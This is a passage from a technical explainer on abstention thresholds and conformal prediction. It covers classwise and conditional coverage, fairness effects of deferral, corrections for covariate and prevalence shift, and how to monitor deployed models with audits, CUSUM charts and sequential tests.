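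The correction had this effect even though it left the ranking of patients unchanged. A pooled threshold mixes the nonconformity scores of survivors with those of patients who died. Lowering every predicted risk makes the survivors' outcomes look more typical and the deaths less typical. Because survivors are the large majority, their scores mostly determine the threshold, and the software starts to drop "dies" from its prediction sets. Classwise thresholds depend only on the ranking within each class, so the correction doesn't change the sets they produce. The imaging model shows that a pooled threshold can be just as dangerous without any correction.

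Classwise thresholds prevented most of these releases by sending almost everyone to review. The 31 calibration patients included 7.1 deaths on average, and 77% of divisions had eight or fewer, too few to allow any release. Li and colleagues attribute the heavy review workload to the small number of deaths, but the model's weak discrimination also seems to have contributed. In their results with 61 calibration patients, 85% of patients still went to review, even though only 1% of divisions had too few deaths.

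All 200 divisions reused the same 123 patients, and the researchers excluded patients whose follow-up ended early, so the percentages may not hold at other hospitals. The minimum of nine events doesn't depend on the hospital or the model.

### Individuals, groups and families of shifts

Patients would prefer a guarantee for someone exactly like them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The predictions could have 95% set coverage overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right for enough older patients.

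Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage for every individual without assumptions about the data. If patients differ in continuous measurements such as weight, no calibration patient matches a new one exactly, so the calibration set provides no information about the new patient unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes. Without such an assumption, a method that guaranteed coverage for every patient would have to predict ranges with infinite average width.

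Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee could cover every group above a certain size. Suppose the target is 95% coverage in any group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A pooled guarantee of 99.5% achieves this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. However, this makes the ranges much wider, and the paper proves that no method can do substantially better. The difficulty is that the guarantee must hold even for arbitrary collections of dissimilar patients. If the deployer names a limited number of groups in advance, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35, useful guarantees become possible.

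Mondrian thresholds require groups that don't overlap. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, removed that restriction, so that one patient can count as both over 70 and a patient of hospital B. Their method replaces the single threshold with a sum of adjustments, one for each group the patient belongs to. It fits the adjustments by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average. The fit includes the new patient, with a trial score for each possible answer. For every listed group G, set coverage then satisfies

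1 − α ≤ set coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + m / ((n + 1) · P(G)),

where m is the number of groups, n the number of calibration cases and P(G) the group's share of all cases. The upper limit assumes that scores vary continuously. With 20 groups, 9,999 calibration cases and a group that makes up 10% of patients, set coverage lies between 90% and 92%. With 999 cases the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the formula no longer rules out sets that are far too large.

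The method also protects against changes in the mix of listed groups. If a programme lists five hospitals and one starts sending twice as many patients, the 90% guarantee still holds, provided the distribution of patients within each hospital stays the same. More generally, the deployer can choose a family of shifts in the inputs and get a guarantee for all of them at once, as long as the link between inputs and outcomes doesn't change.

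Choosing that family requires knowing what might change. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that this is usually unknown, and resorts to a generic family for two image benchmarks because the actual shifts were hard to describe. For very broad families, Gibbs and colleagues give up the exact guarantee and estimate how far set coverage will fall short. Their groups also depend only on inputs, so they can't include a group such as "patients with cancer". *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups defined by inputs and answers together, such as cancers at hospital B, but the possible error grows as the group gets smaller.

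### Unequal effects of abstention

Even without conformal methods, a single threshold can help some groups much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five image and text datasets with the standard classifiers of the time. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, raising the threshold until the model answered half of the cases increased accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. When the task was to classify hair colour in photographs, a stricter threshold lowered accuracy in the worst group.

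This happens when a model is confidently wrong about a group. One of the tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It may then miss the fluid in patients without one, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed. If the model is highly confident in those mistakes, a stricter threshold removes the group's low-confidence correct answers and keeps the errors. When the researchers trained models to reach similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, stricter thresholds improved accuracy in all of them. That training requires group labels, which many organisations lack.

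*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that uncertainty concentrates in under-represented groups, so their members are less likely to get an answer from the model. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that fairness checks usually cover only broad groups and can overlook smaller ones within them. Evidence from medicine is still limited because, according to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), the fairness benchmarks for medical imaging don't test deferral.

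Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, applied one possible remedy, equal set coverage, to skin photographs across different skin tones. But Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, found that equal set coverage can widen gaps when a person makes the final decision. They randomly assigned 600 paid online participants to work without help or with one of three kinds of prediction set, and each participant classified 50 items. The table compares pooled sets with groupwise sets, which have equal set coverage. The "gap in benefit" is the improvement in the odds of a correct answer for the most-helped group divided by that for the least-helped group, so 1 means equal benefit.

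| Task | Groups | Gap in benefit, pooled | Gap in benefit, groupwise | Difference in set size, pooled | Difference in set size, groupwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | age | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.75 | 3.16 |
| Occupation from a biography | gender | 1.12 | 1.33 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Emotion from a voice | gender | 1.01 | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

To raise set coverage for a group that is hard for the model, the method has to add answers to that group's sets, and larger sets help people less. For photographs of older people, participants given groupwise sets did slightly worse than those without help, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equal set sizes across groups.

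Their result applies to sets shown to a person, and the participants were not professionals working in their own field. It is a reason to test the lists that doctors see on deferred cases, but it does not justify dropping groupwise limits on released cases, where no one sees the set and so no one would catch a missed disease.

### The dispute over conformal methods in medicine

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues object to the claim that conformal guarantees work with calibration sets of any size, since a hospital usually calibrates only once (*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, 2025). On images of colon tissue with a 90% coverage target, 19% of calibration sets with ten images produced prediction sets with coverage below 85%. The problem disappeared only with 200 images.

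In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) found that conformal sets for skin lesions met the overall target but included melanoma too rarely. They also argue that conformal sets have little value when there are only two possible answers, because a set containing both "benign" and "malignant" gives a doctor no information. A model could meet a 90% guarantee by returning both answers for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the rest.

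The computer scientist Jessica Hullman addressed both enthusiasts and critics in a 2024 blog post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*. She agrees with the critics that conformal prediction sets are not personalised measures of uncertainty and that no method withstands distribution shift without assumptions about the shift. She also warns against using a nonconformity score to detect unusual patients. But she objects to papers that judge all conformal methods by the simplest one, since classwise and groupwise versions exist.

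Hullman is right about what the methods can do, but the lung-cancer audit shows that a classwise guarantee is of little use with seven or eight events. Mehrtens and colleagues acknowledge that separate calibration can fix the problem, but ask whether a hospital with enough extra labels to do this should use them to improve the classifier instead. Improving the classifier is probably the better use for models that rank patients as poorly as those in the audit.

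For choosing which cases to release, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification with a high-probability guarantee, as in *Learn then Test*. Kladny and colleagues say their criticism doesn't generally apply to that method. A deployer can run it on cancers alone and limit the share of them released instead of the overall error rate. The guarantee still applies only to patients like those in the calibration set. In Mehrtens and colleagues' tests, prediction-set coverage fell below its target on tissue images from new hospitals, and recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from those hospitals restored it.

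## What distribution shift does to a threshold

The guarantees described so far require new cases to resemble the calibration cases. A deployer can sometimes repair a threshold without new labels when the inputs or the prevalence change, but needs new labels when the link between inputs and outcomes changes. The deployer often can't tell from unlabelled cases which kind of change has happened, and the repair for one kind can do harm under another.

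### When the mix of inputs changes

In *covariate shift*, some kinds of input become more common and others rarer, but the link between input and outcome stays the same. The error rate above a fixed threshold can then rise or fall. For the insurer in the earlier example, moving from an even mix to 20% accident dates and 80% coverage decisions raised the error rate at a score of 0.90 from 10% to 14.8%. The opposite mix would have lowered it to 5.2%.

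*Importance weighting* estimates the new error rate from the old labels. Each calibration case x gets the weight

w(x) = share of such cases in the new domain / share in the calibration set.

Here dates get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and decisions get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If the insurer has 500 labelled outputs of each kind at that score, with 10 errors among the dates and 90 among the decisions, the weighted error rate is (10 × 0.4 + 90 × 1.6) / 1,000 = 14.8%. The insurer can repeat this calculation for the accepted cases at each candidate threshold. But the Clopper-Pearson bound no longer applies directly, because it counts every case equally.

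Uneven weights also make the estimate less precise. A common rule of thumb for the loss is the *effective sample size*,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which is 735 for the insurer's 1,000 labelled outputs. If decisions had made up 1% of the calibration set and then became 99% of the new cases, the effective sample size would be about 10. Almost all the weight would fall on the ten labelled decisions.

Deployers rarely know the weights, so they usually estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. They turn the classifier's probability c that an input is new into the odds c/(1 − c), adjusted for the sizes of the two samples. Afrin and Shihab tested this method on an artificial covariate shift, built so that weighting should help. Estimated weights lowered the Brier score of a Platt correction from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did.

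The method also requires every kind of new case to appear in the calibration set. In the audit's real domain shifts, the classifier typically separated old and new questions perfectly, so the old questions were not a reliable guide to the new ones. The effective sample size did not reveal this problem. It was 23.9 out of 24 because the weights were almost equal. A deployer should therefore also check how easily the classifier separates the two domains.

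### Weighted conformal prediction

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) applies the same weights to prediction sets. Ordinary conformal prediction counts all calibration scores equally when computing the quantile. Here, calibration case i counts for w(xᵢ) / (W + w(x)), where W is the total of the calibration weights and x is the new case. The new case counts for w(x) / (W + w(x)), and its unknown score is treated as infinitely high. The threshold is the score at which the running total of these shares, from the lowest score up, reaches 1 − α. With the right weights, coverage in the new domain is at least 1 − α.

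If the new case holds more than α of the total weight, no finite score is high enough to serve as the threshold, so the prediction set contains every possible answer, which amounts to abstention. Suppose α = 0.10 and the new case belongs to a kind that is ten times as common as before. A finite threshold then requires calibration weights that add up to at least 90, which takes about 90 cases because the weights average about 1. Without a shift, nine cases would be enough.

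Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, where the prediction set is a range of values. With a 90% target, ordinary sets contained the true value 90.2% of the time on average without a shift and 82.2% under an artificial shift. Using the true weights raised the average under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more across random splits because the effective sample was smaller.

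*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) used estimated weights and a 95% target. The table gives its results for five datasets where only the mix of inputs changed and the old and new inputs still overlapped.

| Quantity predicted | Effective sample size | Cases abstained on | Set coverage on the rest |
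|---|---|---|---|
| Water resistance of yachts | 7 | 76% | 90% |
| Heating load of buildings | 12 | 54% | 94% |
| Strength of concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% |
| Wear in a ship's gas turbine | 130 | 0% | 94% |
| Output of a power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% |

The method abstained because it had too few relevant calibration cases, and better weights would not have reduced the abstentions. On the six datasets where the researchers knew the true weights, it abstained on 28% of cases with the true weights and 26% with estimated ones.

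The researchers then tested cases entirely outside the training range, such as concrete older than any in the training data. Weighted conformal prediction abstained on 98% of those cases. Eleven other methods always gave an answer, and their average set coverage was 46%. Abstaining was the right response, but the few answers the weighted method did give were not always reliable. For concrete, it answered only about eight cases per run, with set coverage of 67%.

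The overlap problem is worse for text, because a classifier can usually find some difference between two sets of prompts. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) convert each prompt into several hundred numbers that represent its meaning, and estimate the weights from those numbers. They also replace the new prompt's weight with the largest calibration weight. Suppose the calibration weights total 200, the largest is 5 and the new prompt's is 50. The new prompt would then hold 20% of the total weight, which is more than α = 0.10, so the set would contain every answer. After the replacement it holds 2.4%, and the set can be shorter.

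On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Lin and colleagues report more reliable set coverage than standard conformal prediction, especially under large shifts. But the replacement discards a warning, because a very large weight indicates that few calibration prompts resemble the new one. The original proof doesn't cover the altered weights, so they derive new coverage bounds. Like other conformal sets, theirs do not limit selective risk.

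### When prevalence changes

In a *prevalence shift*, also known as label shift, sick patients look the same as sick patients did before, and healthy ones look the same as healthy ones did, but the proportions differ. If the score is a calibrated probability of disease, the correction works on its odds:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)],

where π is the prevalence. A score of 0.90 has odds of 9. If prevalence falls from 20% to 5%, the new odds are 9 × (0.05/0.95) / (0.20/0.80) = 1.89, which is a probability of 0.65.

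At a score of 0.90, the error rate for the output "disease" has risen from 10% to 35%. The output "no disease" has become safer, since a patient with a score of 0.10 used to have a 10% chance of disease and now has a chance of about 2%. To keep the error rate for "disease" at the threshold to 10% or less, the hospital has to raise the threshold on the uncorrected score from 0.90 to about 0.98.

Under a pure prevalence shift, the share of sick patients who score above any threshold stays the same, as does the share of healthy ones. A classwise limit on the share of cancers released therefore still holds, but a limit on selective risk may not. For pooled prediction sets, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes weights based on the outcome instead of the input. In the example, calibration patients with the disease would get a weight of 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, and the others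 0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.19. Correcting the scores can be dangerous when the threshold is pooled, as the lung-cancer audit showed.

The new prevalence may itself be unknown. If the model flags a share f of the new patients, and its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) are unchanged, then

π_new = (f − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity − (1 − specificity)).

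If a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 13.5% of patients, the estimated prevalence is 5%. This estimate needs no labels from the new patients, but it is wrong if anything besides prevalence has changed.

Afrin and Shihab found the same dependence in a related method that estimates the change from unlabelled scores. When they artificially changed only the share of correct answers, the method lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. Using the true change instead of the estimate lowered it to 0.173. On real domain changes, the method made results worse about half the time.

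### When the link between input and outcome changes

When borrowers repay less often after a recession, as in the earlier example, their applications look the same and the model gives them the same scores, so coverage doesn't change. The error rate does change, and the lender learns of it when loans go unpaid.

Lawal and colleagues include a case of this kind, using cheap air-pollution sensors on an Italian street. They trained models on readings up to December 2004 and tested them on the following winter. For any single input variable, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, but cold weather and ageing had changed how the sensors responded to carbon monoxide. From December to March, the 95% intervals from one standard method contained the true value only 69–74% of the time. Weighted conformal prediction abstained on 68% of readings and reached 95% set coverage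 on the rest, though its theory did not guarantee this. The weights correct for changes in how often an input occurs, but they cannot show that the same input now has a different outcome.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration without new labels or further assumptions. They compare two possible worlds in which every case in the new domain has the same input and the same score. The model is right on 25% of these cases in world A and 75% in world B.

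A deployer without new labels sees the same data in both worlds, so any method must return the same corrected score q in both. The calibration error of q is |q − 0.25| in world A and |q − 0.75| in world B. Because 0.25 and 0.75 are 0.50 apart, at least one of these errors is 0.25 or more. Choosing q = 0.50 minimizes the larger error, but still leaves an error of 0.25 in both worlds.

If the threshold should be 0.60 given the costs, the deployer should defer these cases in world A and accept them in world B. No rule based on the available data can do both. Deferring everything keeps the error rate down in either world but causes unnecessary reviews in world B. Importance weighting avoids the problem by assuming that the link is unchanged, which the unlabelled data can't confirm. In this extreme example, a few labels are usually enough to tell the worlds apart. With 11 labelled cases, a simple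 majority identifies the right world about 97% of the time.

### A drop in sensitivity in endoscopy

Real shifts often combine several changes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a group of five neural networks to classify images of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. In one test they split the images at random between training and testing, and in the other they trained on 837 images of one size and tested on 5,909 of other sizes. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when the model is certain.

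| | Random division | New image sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94.5% | 41.7% |
| Specificity | 97.9% | 87.4% |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 68.3% |
| Average entropy, correct outputs | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Average entropy, wrong outputs | 0.51 | 0.41 |

On images of the new sizes, correct outputs were less certain and wrong ones more certain, so the scores separated them less well. The models in the second test also had far fewer training images, and image size may be correlated with the equipment or the part of the body, so size may not be the only cause.

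Abstention recovered part of the loss. Accepting only the 25% of images with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 68.3% to 85.2%. Most of the gain came from normal images. Among accepted images, specificity was 98.5%, but sensitivity was still only 61.1%. These rates imply that about 18% of the accepted images that the model labelled normal were abnormal. The paper concludes that abstention reliably identifies confident normal cases, but a hospital could not use those labels to discharge patients at that error rate.

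Temperature scaling with labels from 30% of the new images (roughly 1,770) reduced the calibration error from 0.172 to 0.039, but it did not improve discrimination. The AUROC for telling abnormal from normal images stayed at 0.72, compared with 0.99 in the random division. A hospital could then set a threshold that reflected the model's actual accuracy, but it would have to defer most cases.

The same figures show how a prevalence correction can go wrong. Suppose a single model's sensitivity and specificity changed as they did between the two tests. About 42% of the images in the second test were abnormal, but the model flagged about 25% of all images. If a hospital put the old sensitivity and specificity into the prevalence formula, it would estimate a prevalence of about 25% and lower the disease scores of a model that already missed more than half of the abnormal images.

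### A certificate that failed at another eye clinic

*Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) tested a formal guarantee across sites. The model marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina, and conformal risk control sets the model's threshold so that it misses at most 15% of vessel pixels on average. The photographs came from three public collections, each with its own camera and population. When the researchers moved a threshold from one site to a harder one, the model missed 27% of vessel pixels. The certified limit was still 15%, and nobody could have detected the failure without labels from the new site.

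Correcting the scores at the old site and recomputing the threshold there could not help, because the new threshold would select the same pixels as the old one. Importance weighting also failed. A classifier could tell the clinics' images apart almost perfectly, so the image distributions overlapped too little for the weighting to work.

Six labelled images from each new site were enough to restore a valid certificate. Six is also the smallest number that standard conformal risk control can use with a 15% limit, since 1/(6 + 1) is just under 0.15. The method's guarantee holds only in expectation, so a clinic that wants protection against an unlucky draw of images would need more than six.

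### Confidence when evidence is missing

A model may also receive less information than it did during calibration. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 Google model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with up to 18 frames of each video and then with only six. The model's median stated confidence was 0.9 both times.

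A fixed threshold of 0.71 held up well when two-thirds of the frames were removed. The error rate among accepted answers was 9.4% with all the frames and 9.3% with the remaining six, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not reflect a lack of evidence, but calibrated confidence should follow accuracy, and accuracy hardly changed. With no threshold, the error rate rose by only 3.8 percentage points, and average stated confidence fell by 2.8 points.

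A variation of the experiment supports Ortiz's conclusion better. When the model saw only the first half of a video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but its average confidence, this time measured from token probabilities, fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. When accuracy falls this much and confidence barely changes, more errors will pass a fixed threshold.

### Falling back to a stricter threshold

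In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare for unknown shifts. Their system is for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for instance to route a customer's message to the right department. A small added model estimates the risk of error from several signals, including the highest option probability, its lead over the runner-up and the number of options.

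The system uses *Learn then Test* to certify one threshold on familiar tasks and another on two deliberately different tasks, science questions and emotion labelling. It switches to the stricter threshold if an input looks unfamiliar or an alarm detects drift in the incoming cases. The stricter threshold is still a precaution against new kinds of shift, but it carries no guarantee for them.

The researchers tested two small Qwen3 models on nine kinds of shifted data, with three training runs each. The table shows coverage and how many of the 27 tests had an error rate above the 10% limit among accepted cases.

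| Method | Coverage, 0.6B model | Tests over the limit | Coverage, 4B model | Tests over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, certified threshold | 43% | 15 | 56% | 5 |
| Conformal sets, accepted if they hold one answer | 54% | 14 | 74% | 9 |
| SHIFT-JEV | 33% | 4 | 60% | 6 |
| SHIFT-JEV's score, stricter threshold for every input | 33% | 3 | 53% | 2 |

SHIFT-JEV did much better than the simple probability on the smaller model, but not on the larger one. The counts were four and six with or without the switch for unfamiliar inputs. Using the stricter threshold for every input gave the fewest failures. Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

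The drift alarm seems to have helped more. On general-knowledge questions, the share of simulated streams with an error rate above 10% fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one. However, the comparison system had a different risk score and threshold, so the alarm may account for only part of the difference. On customer requests that often matched none of the listed options, the smaller model did worse with SHIFT-JEV. Coverage fell from 14% to 5%, and the share of streams over the limit rose from 20% to 38%.

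### Deferring cases that look unfamiliar

Researchers have known for years that a model's own probabilities are a weak basis for deciding when to abstain on unfamiliar inputs. As Ortiz recounts, Kamath and colleagues showed in 2020 that abstention based on these probabilities failed when questions came from a new domain, and proposed a separately trained calibrator instead. Common advice is to go further and defer more cases whenever inputs look unfamiliar.

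Abstaining when confidence is low works when the model makes mistakes because it has too little data. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the example of recommending films to new users, where the number of past ratings is a useful confidence score. The same score fails when tastes change, because a film with thousands of old ratings scores highly even if those ratings are out of date. When Doku trained on earlier film ratings and tested on later ones, tightening a threshold on the number of ratings lowered accuracy about as often as abstaining at random did. Scores that used recent behaviour or disagreement among several models did better but did not remove the problem.

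SHIFT-JEV tests the advice directly on language models. Distance from familiar inputs, used alone, was almost useless for ranking individual errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. Across three different limits, adding distance to the risk score increased the number of tests over the limit from 16 to 20 of 81 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger. Some unfamiliar tasks were easy, while some knowledge questions resembled the familiar ones and still drew confident wrong answers. SHIFT-JEV also deleted the correct option from some questions, which made every possible answer wrong. Because the question text was unchanged, the system treated none of these cases as unfamiliar, and it answered about 60% of them.

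Confidence can remain useful even under a large shift. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut, 2026) tests three models trained to outline liver tumours on scans of 103 patients, almost none of whom had small ones. On scans of 133 patients from other collections, the models missed about two-thirds of small tumours. Their confidence was badly calibrated but still tended to be lower on scans they outlined poorly. This is partly because a rule gave zero confidence to any scan on which a model found no tumour. Every test scan contained a tumour, so an empty result was always wrong. In a clinic, many empty results would be right, and the same rule would send those healthy patients to a radiologist.

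The smaller model in the SHIFT-JEV tests did so badly on unfamiliar banking requests and financial tweets that even its 5% most confident answers were wrong 30–60% of the time. No useful threshold on its confidence could have met a 10% error limit. Unfamiliarity is a good reason here to defer the whole domain rather than individual cases. The drift alarms reliably detected such changes, and in the retinal study a check that used only unlabelled images flagged the new sites. A deployer who sees such a warning should send every case from the new source to a person and use that person's decisions as labels. If these labels show no model errors in 45 cases the model would have accepted, the earlier calculation would support an error rate below 5% on such cases.

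## Monitoring and resetting a threshold in use

A person decides every deferred case, so the deployer gets a label for each one. Accepted cases usually go unchecked. The labels collected in normal use therefore come from below the threshold, but selective risk is the error rate above it. If a model starts making confident mistakes, its error rate on deferred cases may not change.

Some of these mistakes are discovered later, but slowly. A cancer that the software missed may be found only at the woman's next screening, two or three years later. Cancers that cause symptoms sooner are found first, so the outcomes known after six months are not representative.

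### Auditing accepted cases

To measure selective risk, the deployer has to pick accepted cases at random and have a person decide them, preferably without seeing the model's output. Complaints are no substitute, because they reveal only the errors that somebody notices. The number of audited cases depends on the usual error rate p₀ and the higher rate p₁ that the deployer wants to detect:

n = [1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

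The 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real rise at 80%. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 390 audited cases. The deployer would expect about 8 errors in those cases at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise an alarm at 13 or more. Detecting a rise to 3% takes about 1,400 cases, and detecting a rise to 6% takes about 116.

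In the earlier staffing example, the model accepted 700 cases a day. If the organisation audits 2% of them, or 14 a day, it needs 28 days to audit 390 cases. If the error rate doubled on the first day, the model would make about 390 extra errors in that time, at a cost of 39,000. Auditing 5% shortens the wait to 11 days and cuts the extra errors to about 156. The additional reviews cost 84 a day, so they pay for themselves if such a doubling happens slightly more than once a year.

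Auditors also make mistakes. If they are wrong on 2% of yes-or-no decisions, error rates of 2% and 4% appear as 3.9% and 5.8%, and the audit needs about 720 cases instead of 390 to tell them apart. Having a second person check each case where the auditor disagrees with the model removes most of this problem with little extra work, because disagreements are rare.

The audit rate can vary with the score. Errors are most likely just above the threshold, so a deployer might audit 10% of the cases there and 2% of the rest. The deployer then weights each audited case by 1 divided by its chance of selection, here 10 or 50. Suppose 500 audits near the threshold find 25 errors and 300 audits of higher-scoring cases find 3. The estimate is 25 × 10 + 3 × 50 = 400 errors among 20,000 accepted cases, or 2%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 3.5%.

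Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, use the same weighting when outcomes arrive late and an organisation can follow only a few cases at a time, as in medical follow-up. If the organisation knows only the maximum delay, the best policy under their error bound is to decide at random, as each case arrives, whether to follow it for that full period or not at all. If it follows too many cases, every place fills and it misses the outcomes of the next ones. For a run 150 times as long as the maximum delay, their analysis suggests that around five places could be enough for the long-run average to approach its target about as fast as with unlimited follow-up. But five places are far too few to detect a change quickly. If each outcome takes 1,000 cases to arrive, five places yield about five labels per 1,000 cases, so collecting 390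 labels would take about 78,000 cases.

### Signals that need no labels from accepted cases

Deployers can watch other signals daily at almost no cost, but each can mislead in both directions.

| Signal | False comfort | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | Borrowers repay less after a recession, but their applications and scores look the same | More easy cases arrive, and the scores rise |
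| Deferral rate | An overconfident new version defers fewer cases, which looks like progress | A clinic sends blurred scans, and the model rightly defers them |
| Disagreement with reviewers on deferred cases | Confident errors stay above the threshold, where no reviewer sees them | New reviewers apply a different standard |

The deferral rate reacts fastest. A rise from 30% to 35% in one day's 1,000 cases is more than three times the usual random variation. Disagreement between reviewers and the model is harder to interpret because it also depends on the threshold. Under a stricter threshold, reviewers see easier cases, so disagreement falls even though the model has not improved.

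Some methods estimate the error rate itself without labels, using the model's confidence to fill in the missing outcomes. They work only if that confidence stays calibrated, which a shift may well prevent. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, tested one such method on an image classifier while gradually adding noise to the images. The true error rate passed the limit at step 600, but the method had raised no alarm by the end of the test. Label-free signals are a good reason to audit more cases, but it isn't safe to cut back on audits just because there has been no alarm.

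### CUSUM charts

A single day's audit is too small to show much. A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page devised in 1954 for factory quality control, adds up small deviations until they are too large to be chance. Let xᵢ be the performance measured in period i, μ its normal average and σ its normal standard deviation. The chart keeps two running sums:

high sum = max(0, previous high sum + xᵢ − μ − kσ)

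low sum = max(0, previous low sum + μ − kσ − xᵢ).

A two-sided CUSUM chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds hσ. The allowance kσ, usually half the change the deployer wants to detect, keeps ordinary variation from accumulating in the sums.

*Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) tested the chart on cancer-free mammograms. The researchers ran a cancer-detection model on 100 examinations a day for 60 simulated days, then applied a noise-reducing filter to the images for another 60. Average specificity rose from 0.837 to 0.876, with a standard deviation of 0.025. With k = 0.5, each day after the change adds about 0.876 − 0.837 − (0.5 × 0.025) = 0.0265 to the high sum. With h = 5, the limit is 5 × 0.025 = 0.125, which a sum starting from zero would pass on the fifth day. The table gives the averages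 over 1,000 runs.

| h | k | Days to detect the change | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 285 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 990 |
| 4 | 1 | 7.1 | about 15,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 8.9 | no false alarms |

These delays are short because the researchers knew each day that every examination was free of cancer. A clinic would wait much longer for that information. The researchers tracked specificity because the data contained few cancers. But a filter that erased signs of cancer could also raise specificity, and the chart would show this as an improvement.

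Detection is slower when the change is small relative to the noise. In another simulation, average performance fell from 0.86 to 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The chart took 27 days to detect the drop with h = 4 and k = 0.6, and 424 days with h = 5 and k = 1. In the slower setting, the allowance k was larger than the drop, so the sum could reach its limit h only through random variation.

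For the organisation that audits 14 accepted cases a day, weekly totals make more sense than daily ones. With 98 audits a week and a normal error rate of 2%, σ is about 1.4 percentage points. If the rate doubles, a chart with k = 0.7 and h = 4 takes about six weeks to raise an alarm. The organisation also needs an initial stable period to measure μ and σ. If the model is already failing during that period, its error rate then becomes the baseline.

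In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) propose CUSUM charts for groups on which a mammography model performs poorly. They simulated drift by changing one group's share of each batch, and report that the charts detected it quickly. Separate charts can catch a decline that the overall average hides, but using more charts produces more false alarms. Twenty independent charts that each give a false alarm every 990 days would together give one about every 50 days.

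### Tests that allow constant checking

A deployer who runs an ordinary 5% test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that deployers can check after every label without increasing the chance of a false alarm:

1. Choose a tolerated increase in the error rate, such as two percentage points.
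2. From labelled cases collected before deployment, compute an upper confidence bound on the original error rate.
3. After each new label, compute a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since deployment. This bound has to hold at all times at once, so it is looser than an ordinary one.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerated increase.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen δ. Labels can come late or in batches, and the deployer can replace the original error rate with a fixed limit, such as 5%. A change in the cases that doesn't affect the error rate is not a reason for an alarm.

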